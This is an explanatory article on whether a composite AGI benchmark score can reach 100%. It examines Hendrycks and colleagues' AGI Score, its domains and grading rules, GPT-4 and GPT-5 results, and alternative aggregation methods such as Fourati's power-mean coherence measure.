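# Can a Composite AGI Benchmark Score Reach 100%, and What Limits It?

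## What a composite AGI score measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with a person's breadth of ability, rather than one that only plays chess or only translates. A composite AGI score is an attempt to measure how close a system comes to this by combining results from several kinds of mental task into one number, with 100% standing for human level. The best-known version is the AGI Score, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

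Both of those models are now old. In the second half of 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, was covering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 4 series. The tests that separate the best models have moved towards long, multi-step tasks done with software tools. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still listed only the two original scores, so 57% describes a model from 2025 and is not a current result.

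### What AGI means

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could do any work that now needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) and add that people now often use the term as shorthand for almost any very capable system.

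Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both mental versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth). The definition leaves out motor skill and touch, so the system does not need a body. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues reject this test because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. They distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people in virtually every field, and from "replacement AI", which would do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

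A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A domain is a broad ability, such as mathematics or visual processing, that one or more benchmarks may represent. A system's cognitive profile is the list of its domain scores. A composite score is a single number computed from results in several domains or benchmarks.

### Why people want one number

Economists and statisticians debated composite scores for countries long before anyone debated them for AI. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD published with the European Commission, uses as its running example a technology index built from indicators such as patents, telephones and years of schooling. Its case for a single figure is mostly practical. People find one number easier to read than many separate indicators, they can follow it over time, and it attracts the press. The handbook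 also warns that a composite can hide serious failings in some dimensions, especially when its makers do not show how they built it.

AI has its own reason for combining benchmarks, which is that each one becomes less useful as systems improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes progress as outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, because it no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many old and new benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models from different years can be compared.

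Some statistical evidence also supports the idea. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. One number is therefore a fair summary of which models are ahead. But as Epoch AI acknowledges, the correlations somewhat overstate how good a summary it is, because a model from 2019 and a model from 2025 will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Rankings of models of the same age may differ much more between benchmarks.

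### Where the list of abilities comes from

The ten domains of the AGI Score come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory rests on factor analysis, in which psychologists give a large group of people a battery of tests, such as vocabulary, number series, mental rotation and digit recall, and measure how strongly each pair of tests correlates. They then look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce the table of correlations. The simplest version has one factor, and each test's correlation with that factor is called its loading. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a group of tests correlate with each other more strongly than this predicts, the analyst adds a factor for that group.

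People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and this pattern yields a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. The CHC hierarchy has *g* at the top, then broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing, and then narrow ones, such as recalling a list in order. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* gives nine broad abilities and over 100 narrow ones, though the counts differ between accounts. Psychologists also redraw the boundaries between abilities. Learning efficiency and retrieval fluency used to form one broad ability, as *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* notes, and now count as two. The AGI Score weights its domains equally and has separate ones for storing and retrieving memories, so together they make up 20% of the total, where a single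 domain would have made up 10%.

The theory is less unified than its name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the name dates from 1999, when the test author Richard Woodcock needed a common term for two similar models and got Horn and Carroll to agree to one. McGrew, who is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*, worked with both Horn and Carroll. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that corresponds to no real ability, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but conceded that it could be a mathematical artifact. Their disagreement does not affect the AGI Score, which is a sum of points and includes no estimate of *g*.

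The meaning of a composite score depends on whether categories of human ability are a sensible way to divide up a machine's abilities. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, says that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) list of human abilities can give a test battery good coverage even if AI abilities are not related to one another as human abilities are. Reynolds collects mixed evidence on this. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, but they could not interpret the four narrower factors beneath it. Krakauer, in a preliminary analysis of just four benchmarks, found that one component captured 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. If that result holds up on more benchmarks, a single number summarises the earlier models better than the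 later ones.

### Four choices behind every total

The designer of a composite score must choose the domains, the tests that represent each domain, the scale for the results, and the aggregation rule, which is the formula that combines domain scores into a total. To see how each choice affects the score, suppose a hypothetical system gets 90% of the answers right in mathematics, 60% in visual processing and 30% in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information and use it in later sessions. The plain average is 60%. Each later row of the table changes one of these choices but not the system.

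| What changes | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (90 + 60 + 30) / 3 | 60% |
| Domains: reading and writing, where the system gets 96%, replaces memory | (90 + 60 + 96) / 3 | 82% |
| Tests: a harder visual test, on which the system gets 30% | (90 + 30 + 30) / 3 | 50% |
| Scale: each result as a share of what people average (90%, 80% and 60%) | (100 + 75 + 50) / 3 | 75% |
| Scale: full points at a pass mark of 80%, none below it | (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 33% |
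| Aggregation rule: geometric mean | cube root of 90 × 60 × 30 | 55% |
| Aggregation rule: lowest domain score | 30 | 30% |

Real composites differ in all these ways. Burnell and colleagues list ten abilities, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, but the two lists are different. Burnell and colleagues include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) as separate abilities. They have no separate entry for mathematics, and they treat speed as a measurement separate from the ten, partly because it also depends on hardware. Since both lists draw on research into human cognition, that research evidently does not determine the domains on its own.

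Changing the tests in a composite benchmark can lower its top score even when no model has become worse. Artificial Analysis introduced new tests in version 4.0 of its composite Intelligence Index in January 2026, and the top score fell from 73 points on the previous version to 50, The Decoder reported.

The handbook describes two methods of scaling results. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest result in the group from each result and divides by the range, so the best performer always gets 1, and 100% means only "best so far". Scaling by distance to a reference compares each result with a chosen standard. A claim about human level needs this second method, with a human baseline as the standard, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same test. Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of people whom a system outperforms, using a representative sample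 of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

Reynolds points out that adding law and mathematics scores together treats a gain of 0.05 as the same amount of improvement in each subject. Putting both scores on a 0-to-1 scale does not show that the two gains are equal.

Aggregation rules differ mainly in how compensatory they are, meaning how far strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. In a plain sum, ten extra points in mathematics fully cancel ten missing points in memory. A geometric mean allows less compensation, and using the lowest score as the composite allows none. Hendrycks and colleagues use a sum with a weight of 10% for each domain, and describe these weights as one of many possible configurations. The handbook is right to call weights value judgements, whatever the method behind them, and this includes equal weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*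 (2025) recombines the same results with geometric means, which can never exceed the arithmetic mean at the same weights.

### Scales with a top and scales without one

The AGI Score is bounded because a system cannot earn more than all the points. The Epoch Capabilities Index is open-ended and has no highest possible score, like the Elo system, which rates chess players by their wins and losses against one another. Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and describes these anchors as arbitrary. A score of 150 is informative only when compared with another model's score.

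An open-ended scale can show a model pulling ahead indefinitely, but no point on it means "human level" until people are scored on it too. A bounded scale has a meaningful maximum but can't measure ability above it, so a system that does mathematics far better than any well-educated adult gets the same 10% as one that barely meets the standard.

A benchmark builder can also turn an open-ended result into a bounded one. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the Intelligence Index does this for one of its tests by subtracting 500 from the Elo rating, dividing by 2,000, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, while ratings of 2,500 and 3,000 both become 1 because the formula, not the models' ability, sets the ceiling.

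The performance needed for a maximum score can also change. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis upgraded three of the index's evaluations to newer versions, removed one and reweighted the rest. In August it announced a minor revision that raised one model's score by 2.7 points. Models may never reach the maximum on an index maintained this way, however good they become, because the publisher keeps replacing the tests they have mastered.

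### Three questions about 100%

It is easy to run together three questions about the top of a bounded scale.

Whether a composite AGI score can reach 100% depends on both the AI system and the tests. A system might fall short because it lacks an ability, or because a test has errors in its answer key or a pass mark that hardly anyone could meet.

A single domain can keep the AGI Score below 100%, because the total cannot exceed 90% while a domain worth 10% stays at zero. How long a domain will stay at zero is an empirical question, and how much that zero should lower the total depends on the aggregation rule. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their total "could be misleading" and recommend reporting the cognitive profile with it. Burnell and colleagues propose profiles with no overall total.

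A score of 100% would mean AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the scale that way, but not necessarily under other definitions. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems already are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on stages of capability, human psychometrics or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular results may not hold. The disagreement between definitions will probably persist because they measure different things. For example,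 a perfect total on a fixed battery would not show how efficiently a system learns something new.

Reynolds raises another objection that applies even if one accepts the definition. A system could succeed on tests of law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning because it is generally capable, or because it does well on short tasks with familiar formats and no user interaction. Both explanations predict the same results on these tests, so adding more domains of the same sort can't distinguish them. An evaluator would have to vary the suspected conditions, such as by using longer tasks or unfamiliar tools, and see whether the system still performs well.

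## How the AGI Score is graded, and what GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the AGI Score into ten domains worth 10 points each, so one point is one percentage point of the total. They split the domains into 47 parts worth 1 to 6 points each, most of which correspond to narrow abilities in CHC theory. A grader decides how many points a system has earned in each part and adds them up.

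### What the grader does

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. One example is listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, and another is saying which of two piano notes is higher. Anyone can give a system tasks like these, grade the answers by hand and add the best tests available at the time, so the definition can outlast any single benchmark. But scores from different years may not be comparable. If somebody grades a 2027 model with harder tests than those used for GPT-5, some of the difference between the two scores will come from the tests.

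A fixed dataset would also be easier to game. AI companies sometimes train models on questions very close to those in a well-known test, which raises the models' scores without necessarily improving the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want graders to reword questions, or use similar but distinct ones, and check that the system still does well.

The standard for earning points varies from part to part. Some parts use a benchmark score. A system gets both points for arithmetic if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For science, social science and history, the standard is a 5, the top grade, on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take to try to earn university credit. A 5 often puts a candidate in about the top fifth. For speed, a system has to be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Other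 parts depend on the grader's judgment. To assess natural conversation, for example, a grader talks with the system and decides whether it keeps up without long delays or too many interruptions.

About half of the 100 points have a numerical pass mark, but the share varies widely by domain. All ten reasoning points have one, compared with only two of the ten for working memory and one of the ten for long-term memory storage.

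Reaching a benchmark threshold does not always earn the points. For deduction, a score of 86% on the logic benchmark LogiQA 2.0 is enough, provided the system has not memorised the answers. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend, requires human-level results on two benchmarks, but a system that achieved both could still miss the points if the grader found that it failed on similar questions.

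Scores also depend on test conditions. Graders must switch off web search and other tools for many parts, including the one on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Answers a model looks up show little about how reliably it recalls what it learned in training. Search stays on for questions about current affairs. In the speed tests, any time a model spends "thinking" counts against it. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which sets how long the model reasons before answering. Making it reason at length every time might have improved its answers to hard problems and slowed its reaction times.

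### Caps, steps and joint conditions

Under the simplest rule, a system gets all the points for a part if it reaches the threshold and none if it falls short. Several parts have more complicated rules. The results in this table are invented to illustrate how each rule works.

| Part | Rule | Invented result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Capped at two subjects | Top grades in biology and chemistry, failure in physics | 2 of 2 |
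| Science | Capped at two subjects | Top grades in all three | 2 of 2 |
| Induction, text version | Steps at the 50th and 90th percentiles | 49th percentile | 0 of 2 |
| Induction, text version | Steps at the 50th and 90th percentiles | 50th percentile | 1 of 2 |
| Induction, text version | Steps at the 50th and 90th percentiles | 89th percentile | 1 of 2 |
| Visual reasoning | Over 80% on all five tests | 95% on four tests, 79% on the fifth | 0 of 2 |
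| Visual reasoning | Over 80% on all five tests | 81% on every test | 2 of 2 |

Hendrycks and colleagues capped the science score because they wanted to test for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. Social science and history work the same way, with full marks for two of the five social science subjects and two of the four history subjects. The caps seem reasonable, since few educated adults could get top grades in physics, chemistry and biology at once. But they allow a system to get a full score for general knowledge while being ignorant of whole subjects.

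Graders test induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, with Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the solver has to find the pattern and pick the shape that completes it. A system gets 0 points if it scores below the 50th percentile of a human population, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points at the 90th or above. It is graded separately on the puzzles as images and on the same puzzles described in words, for a maximum of 4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues keep both sets of puzzles private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the same test.

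Visual reasoning has the strictest rule. A system must score above 80% on each of five tests: SPACE (a range of spatial puzzles), SpatialViz-Bench (rotating and folding shapes in the mind), CharXiv (reading charts), ERQA (reasoning about physical actions) and ClockBench (reading clock hands). In the table, the system that fails averages almost 92% over the five tests and the one that passes averages 81%. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find gaps, because in an average, excellent chart reading could make up for a failure to read clocks. But it also makes the grade sensitive to luck. A system with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if the results were independent. They would probably be correlated, which would make the figure somewhat higher.

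Visual perception is graded on five tasks: recognising images, captioning images, spotting what is odd in an image, captioning video clips, and spotting what is odd in a video. A system gets 2 points for being proficient at one task and 4 for being proficient at all five, so a model that improves from one task to four still gets 2 points.

### Progress that the points do not show

GPT-5 got zero points on some tests where results had improved a lot. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports raw results for several of the tests behind the score; Khoja also co-wrote the definition. On a subset of SPACE, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, got 43.8% and GPT-5 got 70.8%, about three quarters of the way from GPT-4o's result to the 80% mark. People averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of its position in a space, the result rose from 38.8% to 59.7%,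 against a mark of 90%.

The zeros also cover very different levels of ability. On IntPhys 2, where the system watches a video and judges whether the events in it are physically possible, Khoja and Hiscott found that the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance, while the mark is 85%. The points for vision alone don't show that models were fairly close to the mark on some tests and far from it on others.

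Hallucination is the most extreme case, because 4 points depend on a single threshold. A model earns them only if, without using the internet, it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the very specific factual questions in SimpleQA. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%. A later model that cut this to 6% would be far more trustworthy, but its AGI Score would not change. If its successor then reached 4%, the score would rise by 4 points, which is more than GPT-5 earned for the whole domain of speed.

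When a model's score is close to the pass mark, whether it passes is partly a matter of chance. A model whose true accuracy on one kind of question is 80% will score between about 76% and 84% on a random sample of 100 such questions roughly two times in three. Its chance of passing a test with a pass mark of 80% is therefore close to even, and a difference of one or two points between two models is only weak evidence that one is better.

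The score also doesn't record progress above a pass mark. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get the full 2 points for working memory in text, although GPT-5 can handle far longer texts, because the tasks involve only short lists, such as putting four nonsense words in alphabetical order. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the improvement appears instead in the points for understanding long documents.

A total that stays flat from one model to the next is weak evidence that progress has stopped. A sudden rise might just as well come from several small improvements that happened to reach their scoring thresholds at the same time.

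### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues published the following grades for the two models. The last column is 10 minus GPT-5's score in the domain.

| Domain | Parts and points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Missing for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
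| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, verbatim recall 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
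| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Ten tests, 1 each | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **43** |

The paper's discussion section gives GPT-5's total as 58% in one place, but the domain scores add up to 57%. The 58% is apparently left over from an earlier version.

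GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4. The largest gain, 7 points, was in reasoning, where GPT-4 scored zero. Mathematics added 6. Four came from geometry and calculus, where GPT-4 also scored zero, and two from algebra and probability, where GPT-4 had only the point for basic skill. Reading and writing added 4. GPT-4 processed text in chunks of several letters and had trouble with questions about single letters, such as how many times "t" occurs in "tennessee". It also could not take in long documents.

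Much of the rest came from adding image and sound capabilities. The GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not perceive or generate images or process sound, so it scored zero in both domains. GPT-5 scored 10 points across the two, plus 2 for working memory with images. Those 12 points, out of the 30 gained, reflect a wider range of inputs and outputs as much as better thinking.

Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, while scores in some other domains rose a lot. These three domains account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 was missing. An unchanged score need not mean unchanged ability, as the hallucination threshold shows.

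### Where GPT-5 lost 43 points

GPT-5 lost the most points in long-term memory storage, where it scored 0 out of 10. Graders test this domain in a new session without external tools, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 retained anything appreciable. With full marks for storage, GPT-5's total would have been 67%.

GPT-5 earned 3 of the 10 points for speed, because it reads, writes and does simple arithmetic faster than people. It earned none for searching, comparing, reacting to a signal, choosing between signals, noticing small differences, judging which of two things is larger, or moving a mouse pointer. Several of these tests involve images or sound, which GPT-5 processed slowly.

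Of the 6 points missing from memory retrieval, 4 are for hallucinations and 2 are for fluency. The model did well at producing ideas and words, so it probably lost the 2 fluency points on naming objects in a live slideshow and sketching as many designs as possible within a minute.

In working memory, GPT-5 lost both points for sound, 3 of the 4 for vision, and 1 of the 2 for combining the two. In visual processing, it lost 2 points for perception, 1 for generating images and video, 2 for visual reasoning, and 1 for scanning, which includes finding a way through a maze and counting the people in a picture. In hearing, it lost 1 point each for speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement, and 1 of the 3 for the quality of its voice. It transcribed speech at human level, even with background noise.

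The remaining losses are small. Reasoning loses 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation, and general knowledge loses 1 on culture. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player is told "right" or "wrong" and has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, then notice when the rule changes.

GPT-5 lost more points to poor handling of images and sound than to memory storage, but sorting the losses by domain hides this because they are spread across several domains. Poor handling of images and sound accounts for 6 points in vision, 4 in hearing and 6 in working memory. The 2 points for induction probably belong here too, because Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a Raven's-type test when they got the puzzles in words, and then did better than most people. The total is 18 points, before counting any of the speed tests.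 Fixing only these problems would have raised GPT-5's score to 75%, compared with 67% for fixing only storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on one another. Understanding a film, for example, takes vision, hearing and working memory at once. Poor vision will therefore lower a system's score by more than the nominal 10% weight for vision implies.

### How far graders could disagree

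Hendrycks and colleagues expect that "different people could issue their own estimates" and leave readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable. They published one set of grades for each model and did not estimate how much another grader's would have differed.

More than 20 of GPT-5's 57 points come from parts with no numerical mark. Few people would deny GPT-5 its 4 points for probability and calculus. The points for drawing a complicated diagram or recognising a famous tune are more debatable, as are the 2 points for voice, since one listener may find a synthetic voice natural and another may find it robotic. Disagreement over these parts could plausibly move the total by several points, but it could not bring GPT-5 near 100%, because GPT-5 clearly failed storage and most of the speed tests.

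Aguilera Briones argues more broadly that the score depends on its designers' choices. The list of domains comes from human psychology, but the designers were free to decide how to adapt and weight the tests, which kinds of input to use and what counts as memory, and these decisions can affect the verdict. This criticism is fair, because graders who follow every instruction still inherit choices that someone else might have made differently, and agreement between graders would not show that those choices were right.

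### What the authors say against their own total

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they are uncertain which ones matter most. They do not give extra weight to on-the-spot reasoning, even though tests of it strongly predict people's performance on other mental tests, because the correlation may not hold for AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

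The choice of weights changes the scores somewhat. If storage and retrieval formed a single memory domain, as they did in older versions of CHC theory, there would be nine equal domains and GPT-5 would score 61%. If storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, it would score 51%. GPT-4 would score 28% and 24% under the same two schemes. Neither change would alter the order of the two models or bring either close to 100%.

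Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about what the total hides. They imagine a system with an AGI Score of 90% but 0% on memory storage, and say that a form of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore advise publishing the cognitive profile as well. Two systems could also both score 57% but have little in common, if one had GPT-5's profile and the other had good memory and quick reactions but poor mathematics.

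They also admit that the examples are in English and lean towards the United States. In one, the grader plays the opening of "White Christmas", stops after "I'm dreaming of a White", and asks for the next word. A well-educated adult in another country might not know the song. Finally, a score of 100% requires mastering all the tested abilities, which is a higher standard than a university degree, and it is unclear how many people would meet it.

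### Scores for newer systems

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website had no AGI Score for any model later than GPT-5, and nobody else appears to have published a credible set of grades for such a model.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, autumn 2026) includes a figure of about 54% that looks like an updated AGI Score but contains no new measurement. The paper builds a mathematical model of how relying on AI might change people's own reasoning, and the model needs a number for the ability of machines. To get it, Jolakoski and colleagues use the domain scores of what they call a frontier model, such as 7 for reasoning, 4 for working memory and 3 for speed, which are GPT-5's scores from 2025. They leave out vision and hearing and sort the other eight domains into two groups, which score 14 of 30 points (46.7%) and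 33 of 50 (66%). After rescaling, this becomes about 54% of their human reference value. They say that the figure is a calibration for their model and not a valid comparison of human and machine intelligence.

Other writers have offered opinions about newer models without grading them. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the commentator Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that lets it work as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach 100%. His prediction is hard to turn into points because, if the software keeps notes for the model between sessions, a grader has to decide whether those notes are part of the system's memory or an external tool of the kind the rules exclude. In a note on a later posting of his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the latest models had increased his confidence in an earlier forecast, but he gave no scores.

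After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said publicly that AGI had arrived, despite the lack of a score. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), objected that neither had specified a definition or a test. It cited Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores an unfamiliar game-like environment and must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

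Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ARC-AGI-3 challenge as related to their test of adaptation, which is worth 1 point. Even a nearly perfect result on it would therefore be little evidence about the other 99. The choice of setup could also change Astra's grade. If the pass mark for adaptation were 80% on this benchmark, the same model would fail in one setup and pass easily in the other.

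## How much one weak domain can lower the total

A system with full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero in the tenth would score 90% under a plain average, about 38% under another published formula, and zero under a geometric mean.

### The cap in a weighted average

In a weighted average, each domain adds its weight multiplied by its score. Call the weak domain's weight w and its score s, both running from 0 to 1. The other domains have a combined weight of 1 − w, and they add exactly that much if all of them are full. The total therefore cannot exceed

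(1 − w) + ws = 1 − w(1 − s).

In the AGI Score, each domain has a weight w of 0.1, so a domain at zero caps the total at 90%. Each point the system earns in that domain raises the cap by one percentage point. Even with full marks in every other domain, the system needs at least 6 of the 10 points in that domain to score above 95%.

Losses in several domains add up. Two domains at half marks cost 5 points each, which also caps the total at 90%.

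A domain's weight determines how much it can subtract from the total, but not how much it affects comparisons between systems. Reynolds notes that equally weighted components can still contribute unequally if some vary more than others. In long-term memory storage, an extreme case, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, so the domain lowered each total by 10 points and contributed nothing to the 30-point gap between them.

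### Rules that punish imbalance

Fares Fourati of KAUST in Saudi Arabia thinks 10 points is far too small a penalty for a missing ability. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest component of a complex system limits the whole. A measure of general intelligence should therefore reward adequate ability in every domain, which a plain average does not do.

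Fourati's alternative uses the power mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, p. It raises each domain score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

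Low scores count for more as p falls. At p = −1, a score of 0.1 becomes 10 while a score of 1 stays at 1, so one domain at 0.1 outweighs nine perfect ones.

| Rule | p | Nine domains at 100, one at 10 | Nine domains at 100, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 91 | 90 |
| Power mean | 0.5 | 87 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 53 | 0 |
| Lowest score | minus infinity | 10 | 0 |

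Lowering one domain's score from 10 to 0 barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it reduces the geometric mean (p = 0) to zero because that mean is calculated from the product of the scores. Means with p at or below 0 are non-compensatory in the strict sense that high scores in other domains cannot make up for a zero.

Fourati rejects the lowest score as too crude, since it changes only when the weakest domain improves, and the arithmetic mean as too lenient. Fourati proposes averaging the power mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of the power mean against p, divided by 2. GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%.

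The choice of range matters a good deal, since averaging from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%. Fourati defends −1 to 1 as a moderate range that penalises imbalance without making the score collapse. That is a reason to avoid the extremes, but it doesn't explain why the limits should be exactly −1 and 1.

The area measure is also very sensitive to the first sign of ability in an empty domain. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in storage, from 0% to 30%, and finds that the measure rises substantially. For a system with the other nine domains full, raising storage from 0 to 1 point out of 10 takes the measure from about 38% to about 77%, and the remaining 9 points add only about 23 percentage points. It is hard to believe that the first tenth of a memory is worth more than the other nine-tenths combined, though some memory may well be much better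 than none.

### Where GPT-5's 16% comes from

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although its score of zero on storage would ordinarily make the mean zero. The formula avoids this by replacing any score below one in a million with one in a million.

The geometric mean takes the tenth root of the one-in-a-million floor, which is about 0.25. The other nine domains contribute a factor of 0.61, and 0.61 × 0.25 is about 15%. (Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, which explains the extra point.) With this choice of floor, a complete absence of memory divides the result by about four.

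Other floors give very different results. The table uses GPT-5's published domain scores throughout.

| Lowest score allowed | Geometric mean | Fourati's area measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| One in a million | 15% | 23% |
| One in a billion | 8% | 22% |
| No floor | 0% | 22% |

The area measure is less sensitive to the choice of floor than the geometric mean. It stays at 22% or 23% with any tiny floor, because the negative half of the range contributes almost nothing. With a floor of 0.01, it rises to 36%.

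Fourati suggests treating the floor as the least competence that a test can detect. The lowest result above zero in any domain of the AGI Score is 1 point out of 10, so the floor would be 0.1 rather than one in a million. The first row of the table would then be the right one, and GPT-5's geometric mean would be only 8 points below its plain average. Applying a strict rule requires knowing whether a zero means "none at all" or "too little to earn a point", and the grading is too coarse to distinguish the two.

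The floor also makes the geometric mean depend on whether a score is written as 70 or 0.7, which should not affect an average. Fourati defines the scores as running from 0 to 100, but on that scale a floor of 0.000001 would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. The reported 16% results only if the scores run from 0 to 1. Without a floor, both scales would give the same percentage.

### Zeros inside the domains

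Fourati also applies the geometric mean to the parts of each domain and concludes that the domain scores are themselves inflated. GPT-5's score for reasoning falls from 70% to 19% when the parts keep their original weights, and to about 5% when they count equally. Its scores for vision (40%), hearing (60%) and speed (30%) fall to nearly zero. Fourati therefore regards 24% as an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence.

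This penalty is too severe. Many parts are worth a single point, so even a narrow miss counts as zero. GPT-5's reasoning score drops sharply mainly because it missed the one point for adaptation. Raising the floor from 0.000001 to 0.01 changes the 19% to 48%.

In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks for commonsense, science, social science and history, and none for culture. The plain average is 80%, but the geometric mean with Fourati's floor is 6.3%. The 6.3% is odd, because nobody would say that a person with those marks knows almost nothing.

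### A second test, on 17 benchmarks

To show that the method does not depend on the ten domains, Fourati applied it to 17 benchmark results that Google DeepMind had published for four models from 2025. The results cover science questions, competition mathematics, coding, charts, video, long documents and several other subjects. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at every value of p. Its score on the area measure was 67%, compared with a plain average of 72%.

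Using the harmonic mean instead of a plain average changes some rankings. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain average, 58.2% to 56.5%, but on the harmonic mean it scores 11% and Claude scores 17%. This is partly because GPT-5.1 has a real weakness. It scored 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, while Claude scored 36.2%.

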